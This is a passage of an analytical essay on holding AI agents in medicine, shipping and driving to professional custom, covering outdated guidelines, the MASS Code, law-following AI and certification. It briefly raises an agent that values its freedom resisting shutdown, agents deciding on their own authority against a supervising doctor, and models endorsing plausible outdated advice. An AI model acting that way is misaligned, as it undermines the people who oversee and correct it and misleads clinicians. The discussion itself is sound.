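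Their study of training data is more informative. In the texts used to train OLMo 2, an open model, the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones, because other writers had had more time to cite them. A model that learns from how often people repeat a claim will therefore tend to learn the older advice better.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a better design, with 721 questions that each offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the two wrong answers together only 2.9%, so its mistakes were clearly not random guesses. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop when a model's training data ended.

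*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judged one piece of advice at a time in 4,290 patient scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. The researchers wrote the "outdated" versions themselves, so the result may partly show that the model agrees with anything plausible. That tendency would still be dangerous when a doctor asks the model to confirm an old habit.

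These models are now old, and newer ones were probably trained on more recent guidance. But training can't cover revisions published after it ends, so every model needs some way to receive updates.

### Giving the agent the new text

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. It can work very well when somebody supplies the right document. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommended different treatment. Access to the new guideline raised the model's agreement with it from 51% to 91%.

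Retrieval helps less when the model has to find the document. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. The model's baseline accuracy on current guidance was 79.7% in this part of the study. One set raised it to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the model found the correct guideline but gave the wrong answer after a web search also returned conflicting documents. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* describes a similar error in neurology, where systems merged older sources with newer guidelines.

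A developer can reduce this problem by labelling every document with its date, its place and whatever replaced it, and by removing superseded versions from the search. The model must then apply the new text properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 1,709 guideline revisions, giving 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully applied the revision in only 77.9%. For example, an answer might identify that a treatment had changed but leave out a condition on who should receive it.

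Probably only a minority of these failures involved outdated advice. In Qwen3-4B, the small model studied most closely, only 5.9% of answers kept outdated content, although 41.5% failed to apply the revision in full. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content to 4.3% but made no clear difference to how often it applied the revision in full. Omissions can still matter. Two clinicians checked 300 of the model's answers, found 144 incomplete, and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

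Developers can also retrain the model on the revisions. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, training Qwen3-4B on questions that required matching several similar patients to a shared list of treatments. The model's accuracy in classifying how far cancers had spread rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, and its score on a general test of clinical conversations rose slightly. Simple retrieval raised accuracy to only 59.6% and lowered the general score by more than a quarter. Methods that directly edit the model's stored knowledge lowered the general score by more than half.

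### Tests and panels that expire

An outdated test can penalise an agent for being right. Huang and colleagues had experts check an older set of cancer questions against the latest US guidelines. For liver cancer, 92.2% of the questions still matched, but for lung cancer only 43.8% did. They then compared Qwen3-4B before and after the retraining:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Older liver-cancer questions, mostly still valid | 63.1% | 82.1% |
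| Older lung-cancer questions, mostly outdated | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| New lung-cancer cases, with current answers | 44.8% | 58.4% |

A developer who had only the older lung-cancer questions would have concluded that the update had failed. Every test item should therefore carry the date and place of its source and a date when its next review is due. The time between reviews should depend on the subject. The lung-cancer guideline has four to six new versions a year and the liver-cancer guideline has one to three, so a yearly review might be enough for liver cancer but would be too slow for lung cancer. A new trial or judgment should also trigger an earlier review.

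Expired items are worth keeping, with the year added to the question. A court judges a doctor by the standard at the time of treatment, so an agent that reviews old records needs to know that standard. The models that Guan and colleagues tested were only 25 to 54% as accurate on what an earlier guideline had recommended as they were on current advice.

Where no guideline exists, the developer has to reconvene the panel, which can be slow. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* followed the revision of a 2021 lymphoma guideline from its start in February 2024 to its publication in October 2025. It also had two models with web search propose the changes in advance. Even an incomplete list of proposed changes could help a panel choose which items to reconsider first.

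Small panels are also bad at detecting change. If 60% of a profession supports a practice, the difference in support between two random panels of ten has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a fall from six votes to four could easily be chance. Asking some of the same people again helps. So does keeping the wording the same, since the assessors in *Evergreen* gave different advice when the question changed.

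### Improvement or erosion?

Monitoring is quicker and cheaper than a panel. A program can compare recent conduct with earlier conduct and raise an alarm when they differ. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 ships in the invented record of crossings passed at 0.4 miles, and five years later 600 of 1,000 similar ships do. The increase of 30 percentage points is about 14 times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real.

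The program cannot tell whether the shorter passing distance is a change for the better. Ships may now have better steering and exchange their planned routes, so that a pass at 0.4 miles is as safe as one at 1.0 mile used to be. Or companies may have tightened their schedules, and officers may have cut the margin a little at a time without an accident. Both histories could produce the same tracks, so an agent that keeps learning from recent traffic would copy the new distance in either case. More tracks would measure the change more precisely but would not show what caused it.

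Outcomes are the most direct further evidence. If close passes have become safer, collisions and near misses per close pass should have fallen. Accidents alone are a poor guide when they are rare. Shuttles had launched 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last flight, but even with a 1-in-25 chance of failure on each flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38% (0.96²⁴). Near misses and minor damage happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. According to Aerossurance, the statistician Edward Tufte believes NASA would probably have decided differently about the launch if the engineers had shown the O-ring results from all previous flights, though it is unclear how much of that data anyone had collected in one place.

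Practitioners' reasons can help as well. If an officer explains the shorter distance by a new steering system, someone can test that explanation by checking whether the change began on ships that have the system. An officer who says "We have always got away with it" gives us reason to suspect erosion. But good paperwork proves little by itself, because NASA's engineers documented their reasons carefully even as their standards eroded.

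Reactions to violations show whether the custom has changed or officers are just breaking it more often. If masters still reprimand officers who pass at 0.4 miles, the old custom survives. If nobody objects any more, the custom has probably changed, but perhaps for the worse. People in a trade whose standards are slipping stop noticing anything to object to. After the loss of *Columbia*, the shuttle programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." The developer should therefore also ask people who don't share the habit, such as accident investigators or the fishermen who bear the risk on the same route.

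The developer should compare whatever evidence it collects with the original standard as well as last year's. If the usual distance shrinks by 0.05 miles a year, reviewers will see little to worry about in any one year, but after 12 years the distance will have fallen from 1.0 mile to 0.4. A panel that sees both figures can ask why the other 0.6 miles are no longer needed.

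## Should an agent be held to the human custom, and when may it depart from it?

Some safety margins exist because people are slow, get tired and see badly in the dark. Ship's officers turn early partly to leave time to notice a mistake, and on a foggy coast they call the master partly because one sleepy person can miss a light. Hospitals often have a second nurse check a dangerous dose because people misread labels. An AI agent does not get sleepy, but it can fail in ways that nobody designed these precautions to catch. For example, the larger Qwen model in Warner and colleagues' tests repeatedly referred to the wrong patient.

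A developer therefore has to work out what a custom is for before deciding whether an agent needs it. Calling the master brings in someone who can look at the situation afresh and has the authority to abandon the timetable. An agent with good sensors may not need the second look, but it may still need the authority, which it could get by alerting a person ashore.

### A ship with no one aboard

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by any other available means that suit the conditions, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The rule places this duty on the vessel, not a person, so a ship with cameras and microphones might comply. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, doubt that collecting data without a person's senses counts as watching or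 hearing. They add that a human look-out also filters information unconsciously and makes decisions.

They quote lawyers who disagree about whether automated equipment can serve as a look-out. Ringbom (2019) thought the existing wording could arguably cover such equipment if it gave the person in charge as good an overview as a human look-out would. Coito (2021) replied that sensors had yet to surpass the human eye and ear. Much of this disagreement is about facts that a test could settle. A developer could put the sensors and an experienced look-out on the same bridge and record how soon each notices an unlit wooden boat or a whistle in fog. The answer may well have changed since 2021.

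Good seamanship is harder to transfer because "the ordinary practice of seamen" seems to assume human seamen. In the *Journal of Navigation*, Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied the barriers this requirement poses for autonomous ships. As Miyoshi and colleagues report, Zhou's team expected computers to have better means of keeping a look-out than people, but still wanted Rule 5 amended to permit computer vision alone. The team also read Rule 2 as requiring human intervention in decisions. A ship under remote control could in theory meet that requirement, while a fully autonomous one might need new rules. The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, took a similar view of unsupervised ships in 2018.

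The objection is weaker for precautions that have a physical result. When the wind rises while a ship is at anchor, a machine can measure the strain on the chain, check the ship's position and start the engine. An officer might also feel the anchor dragging, send someone forward to look, or shout to a drifting yacht. If an uncrewed ship has no substitute for these, its lack of a crew is not much of an excuse, because the owner can choose a more sheltered anchorage or have the ship leave before the wind rises.

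### What 130 mariners thought

Between November 2020 and February 2021, Miyoshi and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 130 pilots, captains and officers. The table shows how many agreed with each position.

| Position | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| An autonomous ship should broadcast a signal that identifies it | 96.2% |
| It should count as an ordinary power-driven vessel | 81.5% |
| Its look-out should use both human-like senses and numerical data | 78.5% |
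| It should have to show good seamanship | 73.8% |
| It may break the rules to avoid a collision in a critical situation | 53.1% |
| "In ample time" needs a numerical standard | 43.8% |

Most respondents wanted autonomous ships to have the same duties as other ships, but they also wanted to know when they were meeting one. Three-quarters said they would first identify the ship and then navigate to suit its characteristics. They would have had little reason to take these steps if they had expected it to behave like any other ship.

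Respondents split almost evenly on whether an autonomous ship should be free to break the rules in a critical situation. Of the 61 who said no, 36 thought machines could respond only to situations they had met before. Others feared that a machine's evasive manoeuvres would be unpredictable. Of the 69 who said yes, 40 saw no need to distinguish autonomous ships from crewed ones.

The questionnaire is good evidence that mariners want machines to show seamanship, but weaker evidence of what they would accept after working with them. The answers also differed by nationality. About seven in ten of the non-Japanese respondents thought the rules on restricted visibility would need revising if autonomous ships became common, but fewer than one in five of the Japanese did. Because 90 of the 130 respondents were Japanese, the overall answer was no.

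### Three yardsticks

The simplest standard is whether an agent's conduct would have been acceptable from a competent human practitioner, such as an officer or doctor. Panels, judgments and textbooks already provide evidence of what people do, and those who deal with the agent know what to expect.

The main objection to holding an agent to human custom is that the custom may be too low a standard. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the argument that AI can and should outperform humans on many tasks. For example, an agent that can watch in every direction all night has a poor defence for missing a boat, even if a tired officer would have missed it too.

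That argument supports a stricter standard wherever the machine can do more. Existing rules already require more of a better-equipped agent, so nobody has to amend them. Rule 5 refers to "all available means", so a ship with a working infrared camera should use it when it would help. Rule 6 gives ships with radar six extra factors to consider. In *Brune v. Belinkoff*, the court let juries consider the resources a doctor had.

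One proposal in the workshop report would count an AI agent as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the average for all actors doing the same work, human and AI together. Suppose ships under human command have 2 collisions per 100,000 passages and autonomous ships average 0.5. When autonomous ships make a tenth of the passages, the combined rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. When they make nine-tenths, the combined rate falls to 0.65. An agent with a rate of 1 would meet the standard at first and later fail it, although its conduct had not changed.

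The standard would thus rise as better machines took over, and a court would not first have to find that a trade had lagged, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*. But collisions are so rare that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of passages, and the comparison would be unfair if autonomous ships sailed only in quiet waters. An agent also cannot work out from a rate what to do in a particular encounter.

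Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, suggests comparing an agent with its peers. Under the American Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent normally owes its principal, the person it acts for, the care and competence that agents in similar circumstances exercise. An agent who claims special skills must match others who have them. An AI agent's peers could be other AI agents doing similar work.

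Comparing an agent with other agents shows what is technically feasible. If three agents reliably detect small wooden boats, the developer of a fourth cannot claim that doing so is impossible. But the performance of other agents is a poor minimum standard, because many agents run on the same few models and may share a blind spot. Agreement among ten copies of one model is therefore weaker evidence of good practice than agreement among ten doctors.

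Holding specialised agents to a higher standard may also discourage their use. If a hospital faces more liability for an agent sold as a heart specialist than for a general chatbot doing the same work, it may choose the chatbot, even if patients would be safer with the specialist. A court could avoid this by basing the standard on the task, so that any agent working on heart disease is held to a heart specialist's standard of care.

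The threat of punishment will do little to make an AI agent meet whichever standard a court adopts. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that such agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, and may be insensitive to their reputation. Giving them those motives could make things worse, since an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. The developer therefore has to know the standard beforehand and build it into the agent.

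An agent should probably be held to a stricter standard than human custom for what it notices and how carefully it checks, but not for conventions that work because everyone follows them. In an example from Zhou's team, an autonomous ship can see a conventional ship through fog, but the conventional ship's officer cannot see the autonomous one. The crossing rules apply only to ships in sight of one another. If the autonomous ship's better vision counted as sight, it might hold its course, as those rules sometimes require, while the officer followed Rule 19, which covers restricted visibility and gives no ship the role of holding its course.

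Miyoshi and colleagues conclude that Rule 19 should apply to both ships. That seems right, because neither ship can predict the other if they follow different rules. The autonomous ship can still use its better vision to slow down or turn sooner.

### What Rule 2(b) permits

Rule 2(b) requires due regard to dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, which may make "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". It would not allow an agent to depart from the Rules just because it had found a more efficient way for ships to cross or foresaw a possible conflict two hours ahead.

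Within those limits, departing can be a duty. Under Rule 2(a), an officer who obeys the steering rules into an avoidable collision may be at fault. In the Kobe survey, 47% of respondents preferred an autonomous ship that could never depart from the rules, but such a ship would sometimes be unable to comply with them, because the rules themselves can require departure. Those respondents may have had a broader kind of departure in mind, since the question was about evading "regardless of regulations". Fewer than half of the 130 respondents recognised that principle as part of the COLREGs, which surprised the researchers.

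Rule 2(b) concerns departures from the written rules, but an agent often needs no special permission to depart from a habit. An agent that slows to 10 knots on the foggy coast departs from what most officers do, but it complies with Rule 6.

### Four policies and two cases

An agent that finds a custom unclear or thinks it wrong could follow it anyway, take the more cautious of the accepted options, ask a responsible human, or depart from the custom and explain why. Two invented cases show how differently these policies can work.

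In the first case, an agent plans treatment on a hospital ward under a doctor's supervision. A woman with pneumonia is improving quickly on her second day of antibiotics. The ward's doctors usually continue antibiotics for ten days. The agent has found trials suggesting that five days are enough for patients like her, and some respected doctors already stop at five.

In the second, an uncrewed 60-metre cargo ship is doing 10 knots at night when another ship comes round a headland a mile ahead, on the opposite course and at the same speed. They will meet in three minutes. Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard, but the cargo ship's infrared camera shows an open boat with people in it, close on the starboard bow. The supervisor ashore needs a minute or two just to understand the situation.

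**Following the custom** on the ward means giving ten days of antibiotics. The patient may have a few more side effects, but the harm is probably small, and this is the safest choice legally where courts still define the standard of care by custom. At sea, turning to starboard as usual would run down the open boat.

**An agent could take the more cautious accepted option.** The cargo ship can reverse her engine and lose speed quickly. Officers would recognise this as accepted practice, because Rule 8(e) requires a vessel to slow or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to think. If the other ship turns to starboard as Rule 14 requires, that ship should pass clear, and the cargo ship can make her own turn once the boat is out of the way. Rule 2(b) permits the delay. On the ward, the cautious option is not obvious. Ten days of antibiotics protect against a relapse, while five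 reduce side effects and the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. An agent told only to "be cautious" would have to decide which of these harms to guard against.

**Asking a responsible human** is clearly the best option on the ward. The two plans are identical until the fifth day, so the agent can continue the treatment while it shows the doctor the trials and waits for an answer. The cargo ship cannot wait for an answer, but it should alert its supervisor while it slows. There should be someone to alert, since the MASS Code, the international code for autonomous ships, keeps a human master responsible for each ship.

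A doctor who receives 60 questions a day from an agent will probably start approving its suggestions without reading them. Kolt also worries that human monitoring may not work for agents that act at great speed and scale. An agent should therefore save its questions for cases where the answer could change what it does.

**Depart and explain.** The agent on the ward could stop the antibiotics after five days and record its reasons. A responsible minority of doctors would do the same, so under *Bolam* the treatment itself might be lawful in England. But the agent would be making a decision that belongs to the supervising doctor, even though it had three days to ask. At sea, the ship could turn to port and announce this by radio. If the other ship was already turning to starboard, both would be heading for the same water, and the other ship's officer would have only seconds to hear and believe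 the message.

The better policy depends mainly on how much time the agent has. If it can safely wait, it should ask a human. If it cannot, it should choose an action that other practitioners will recognise and that keeps other options open, and tell a human at once. An unusual manoeuvre makes sense only if the recognised ones would all cause harm. This policy also addresses much of the mariners' objection about unpredictability, because a ship that slows down is easier to understand than one that swerves the wrong way.

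These policies help only if the agent notices that a custom may be wrong. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of how people and language models judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Human jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and the models did too. An agent that reasons this way would probably accept 18 knots on the foggy coast because everyone else goes that fast.

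### Obeying the law against instructions

An agent's instructions may conflict with its duties, as when a shipping company orders its agent to keep 18 knots in fog to save time. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes work, especially in government, developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals instruct them otherwise. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it serves the principal and they expect to get away with it.

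Part of the argument is that loyalty is not enough, because an agent that does exactly what its principal wants will do wrong for a bad principal. Developers could instead give agents ethical values, but few people would want a handful of companies to choose those values for everyone. In a democracy, law has a better claim to legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people largely agree on where to find the law, that legal rules are usually clearer than ethical ones, and that courts can settle disputes about them.

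Custom-based duties have fewer of these advantages. Good seamanship has no authoritative text, the rules' definition of it is circular, and courts settle disputes about it only after a collision. This is a problem for a central part of the proposal, because basic tort law, which includes negligence, is among the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to obey.

They leave open how an agent should decide what an unclear law requires. If it relies on its own reasoning, it may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. American federal judges already do this when they must apply state law to a question the state's courts have not settled. In making its prediction, the agent would have to ignore some ways it could change the outcome, such as hiding the evidence or bribing the judge.

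In *Evergreen*, an agent in the position of *Alexandra 1* in 2019 could reasonably have predicted from the Court of Appeal's judgment that the crossing rules did not bind it. The Supreme Court decided the opposite in 2021. The agent could still have acted safely by staying well away from the channel entrance, which would have been acceptable on either reading of the rules. An agent unsure of the law can often look for an action that complies with both readings.

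*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises a deeper objection. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for loopholes, but an agent that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputed value judgments that law was supposed to avoid. The objection seems especially strong for custom, because so little of it is written down. But the agent has to judge what competent members of a trade would accept, which doesn't require it to consult its own values, and a developer can check its answers against a panel.

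A panel's views can also help determine when an agent should refuse. The agent should not carry out an instruction that nearly all practitioners would condemn, but if a responsible minority would accept it, the agent can state its objection and comply. This test is not sufficient, because officers on the foggy coast might accept the order to keep 18 knots. The agent would have to refuse that order because of Rule 6 and the evidence that radar misses wooden boats.

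Refusing is also simpler for some agents than for others. An agent that drafts contracts can decline and do nothing, but one steering a ship still has to control it. The developer needs to decide beforehand what that agent will do when it refuses, such as slow to a safe speed and tell the company.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to avoid every legal risk, partly because some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop. Medicine probably also needs some departures from custom to develop, since somebody had to be the first to stop antibiotics at five days. That does not mean an agent should depart from custom on its own authority when it can suggest the change to a doctor who is free to try it.

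### Rules and judgment in the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines firm rules with judgment. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec contains a small set of hard rules that users and developers cannot override, mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to physical harm or breaking the law. It also contains a larger set of defaults, which apply unless someone with the authority to change them does so. For unclear cases, it lists considerations to weigh and gives short examples near the boundary between right and wrong answers.

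Professional custom fits this structure fairly well. The legal minimum belongs with the hard rules. The ward's ten-day course is a natural default, which the doctor can change to five. Decided cases such as *Evergreen* could serve as the examples. But good seamanship is itself a legal duty, so a hard rule against breaking the law includes a requirement that nobody can state precisely. A developer could make the clear parts of the custom hard rules and leave the rest to defaults and judgment.

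OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping explicit rules even as models become more capable. Intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, and people need a text they can criticise and revise. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation. For instance, an agent on a ward may not know that the patient lives alone and could not easily return if the infection came back. That is another reason for it to ask before shortening the treatment.

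The company does not think rules can cover everything that matters. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend more and more on broader skills, such as communicating uncertainty and respecting the limits of their authority. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

The most useful part for an agent in doubt is the guidance on side effects, which favours actions that are reversible, proportionate and unlikely to cause bad surprises. This supports slowing the cargo ship over turning her to port, though the guidance was not written for ships. If she slows, she can still turn a minute later, but she may have no time to turn back once she has turned across another ship's bows.

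## Who can certify that an agent meets the custom?

Ship's officers must satisfy several people before they can take charge of a watch. Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, a future officer on a larger ship usually spends at least 12 months at sea in an approved training programme, including six months on bridge duties under a qualified officer. Supervisors on board sign a record of the tasks the trainee has performed. In Britain, an experienced mariner then questions each candidate in person. Officers must renew their certificates at least every five years, and the issuing authority can suspend or cancel them.

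In the United States, doctors pass national exams, work under supervision in a hospital residency (three to seven years in most specialties), and apply to a state medical board for a licence. Doctors usually make up most of the board, which can restrict or revoke a colleague's licence.

An examiner can find out whether a candidate knows Rule 19, but the officers who stood watches with her have seen whether she calls the master when she should, even at two in the morning.

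### One model, many copies

Exams have the clearest counterpart for agents. An agent can go through thousands of simulated encounters overnight, including near-collisions that nobody would stage with real ships. But a pass is harder to interpret. A person who answers 20 questions well has probably learned the rest of the subject, while an agent's abilities can be patchier. In *Reading the Room*, one small model often obeyed a rule that required one invented word and almost never obeyed the same rule with a different word. An agent therefore needs a longer exam than a person, with many small variations on each case.

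For an AI agent, the equivalent of sea time or residency is a trial period in which a human is ready to take over. If 100 ships run the same model for a year, the model gains 100 years of experience. This is in one respect better evidence than a human record, because each ship's year reveals something about the model on all 100 ships, while one officer's good year reveals little about other officers. But the copies also share their weaknesses, so if the model cannot recognise an unlit wooden boat, all 100 ships have that defect at once.

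An agent's licence is easy to withdraw, but doing so has much larger effects than suspending one doctor. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a model working on 300 hospital wards because every ward would lose it, including any that no longer have enough staff to do the work. The threat of suspension also deters only the company behind the agent, since the agent has no career to protect.

A developer can replace an agent's model between two voyages and keep the product's name, which could change the agent's behavior far more than a training course changes an officer's. A useful certificate would therefore identify the model version, its instructions, the sensors and software it works with, and the conditions in which it passed its tests.

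### The MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026. It covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments apply it voluntarily. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), is goal-based, which means that it describes what a ship's systems must achieve and leaves the technology to the designer. For avoiding collisions, it has three levels:

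- **Goal:** The ship navigates safely.
- **Functional requirement:** The navigation system has a means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs to prevent collisions and groundings.
- **Expected performance:** Changes of course or speed are "timely" and within safe operating limits. They follow from an assessment of the risk and do not create another situation with an intolerable risk.

The word "timely" raises the same question as "in ample time" in Rule 8. The chapter on navigation does not mention good seamanship, but it requires compliance with the COLREGs, which do. The Code therefore makes good seamanship binding without defining it. A surveyor cannot determine from the Code whether a turn 12 minutes before the closest approach is early enough. The general benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and autonomous ships have no privilege over other ships.

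The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, issues a MASS Safety Certificate or authorises a recognised organisation to do so. These organisations are mostly classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. A record attached to the certificate sets out how and where the ship will operate, how tasks are divided between people and software, and any departures from the ordinary rules. A control centre ashore needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

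To get approval, the applicant describes the design, assesses its risks and proposes a test plan. The plan should cover unexpected inputs and system faults, and simulation may not replace full-scale tests. While the tests continue, the ship can sail on a provisional certificate that limits it to a stated period and area. Under the Code, remote operators should help to validate the system in real conditions, but the Code does not require independent mariners to judge the ship's manoeuvres.

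Surveyors inspect the ship every year and again after major changes. The Code's examples of such changes include software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. An update that made the ship pass other ships at 0.4 miles instead of 1.0 might affect none of the three. A careful flag state could still order new tests, because the list is illustrative and the operator should also re-evaluate its description of the ship's operations after software changes. The mandatory version of the Code would be clearer if it also listed changes in navigational behaviour.

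The Code keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, so the software does not have to be licensed as a seafarer. The master may work ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. The master approves the voyage plan and must have the means to intervene. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that STCW requires. This keeps someone in charge who has learned the custom in the usual way. It works less well when there is little time. The Code calls for "ample time" for a person to understand the situation and take control, but that is not always possible, as when the cargo ship meets another vessel coming round a headland three minutes away.

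According to IMO (2026), governments will use the voluntary period to gain experience, then adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 that takes effect on 1 January 2032. They have not yet decided what to record in the meantime. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* says that the working group ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for this trial phase, and that the committee invited proposals for its next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of early December there is no decision. Practitioners' judgments of what the ships did would be the most useful thing to collect, along with accidents and equipment failures. The Code already helps with this, because it says ships should keep data for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

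### A "competent and careful" driver

British criminal law already applies a custom-based standard to motorists. A person commits careless driving by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. UN Regulation No. 185 uses the same phrase for automated driving systems. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, describes the draft regulation as requiring, as a general concept, that a system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

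Under the regulation, the manufacturer assembles evidence and an approval authority examines it. The manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The management system includes monitoring its cars once they are on the road. In the safety case, the manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car gives cyclists enough room. The argument would list the situations in which the car meets cyclists, and the evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and real roads. The authority also has to evaluate those test methods.

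Officials can turn the phrase into numbers for some situations, as they did in an older UN regulation, No. 157. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and models how a competent and careful driver reacts when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before it starts braking. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. This works because cutting in is a simple event, but nobody has a comparable formula for when to let another driver out of a side road.

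Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles to guide their decisions on whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents disagreed on which to use, and the commissions left the choice to ministers.

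The draft of June 2026 chooses the careful and competent driver. Officials had asked for evidence the previous summer and received no clear definition, but most respondents described such a driver by listing behaviours. Officials found five themes in the answers: control of the vehicle, hazards, traffic rules, other road users, and road conditions. They wrote one or more principles for each, then added two that apply specifically to automated vehicles, on design limits and on local conditions. In short form, the ten principles are:

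1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for everyone.
7. Interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
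10. Take account of the place where the vehicle will operate.

Most of these principles would suit a learner driver's handbook. None contains a number, but they refer to the Highway Code, which does give some. For example, it advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph. Principle 10 is the most useful for a developer who trains a vehicle on human driving. Under this principle, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober and attentive and who obey the rules, so a record of everything that drivers do would not qualify.

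Officials rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, mainly because too few self-driving vehicles are on the road to measure it. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more dangerous than the average driver. The department cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, but that research covered only 56.7 million miles.

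Testing behaviour avoids the wait, but it assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a good driver in tests will be as safe as a good driver on the road. Ministers will have to check this assumption each year, because the Act requires an annual report on how the vehicles perform.

Someone also has to judge the behaviour. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding comparison, with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. Both approaches rely on experts who already more or less agree on what counts as a pass.

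### What 84 people made of the phrase

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 participants. Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk each had one workshop for drivers and one for people who don't drive. Participants questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios, discussed an automated trip to hospital, ranked different kinds of evidence, and answered a survey before and after.

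| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Careful and competent" is a reasonable benchmark | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| It is not a reasonable benchmark | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| The standard can apply to both people and machines | 54.6% | 89.3% |

The change came mostly from people who had been unsure. Many accepted the phrase only after the organisers showed them a chart that placed careful and competent drivers well above average. The result is good evidence that people will accept a high standard once somebody explains it, but weak evidence that the phrase conveys a high standard on its own. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the benchmark to mean the top 5%. A driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". The sample was also small and did not represent the country.

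The participants knew things a panel of expert drivers might overlook. In Leicester, none of the non-drivers thought most motorists were careful and competent, though most drivers in all three places did. Non-drivers watch motorists from the pavement, where failures to meet the custom are more obvious. People in Norfolk wanted cars that could cope with farm machinery and reverse along a single-track lane. Some drivers there worried that a car that followed every rule rigidly could frustrate other drivers and lead them to behave unsafely.

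Thirty-five of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits as the single kind of evidence they would trust most, 16 chose real-world safety results, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Several also expected checks to continue after approval, because they suspected that companies would let standards slip once they had customers.

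### Prescribing without a licence

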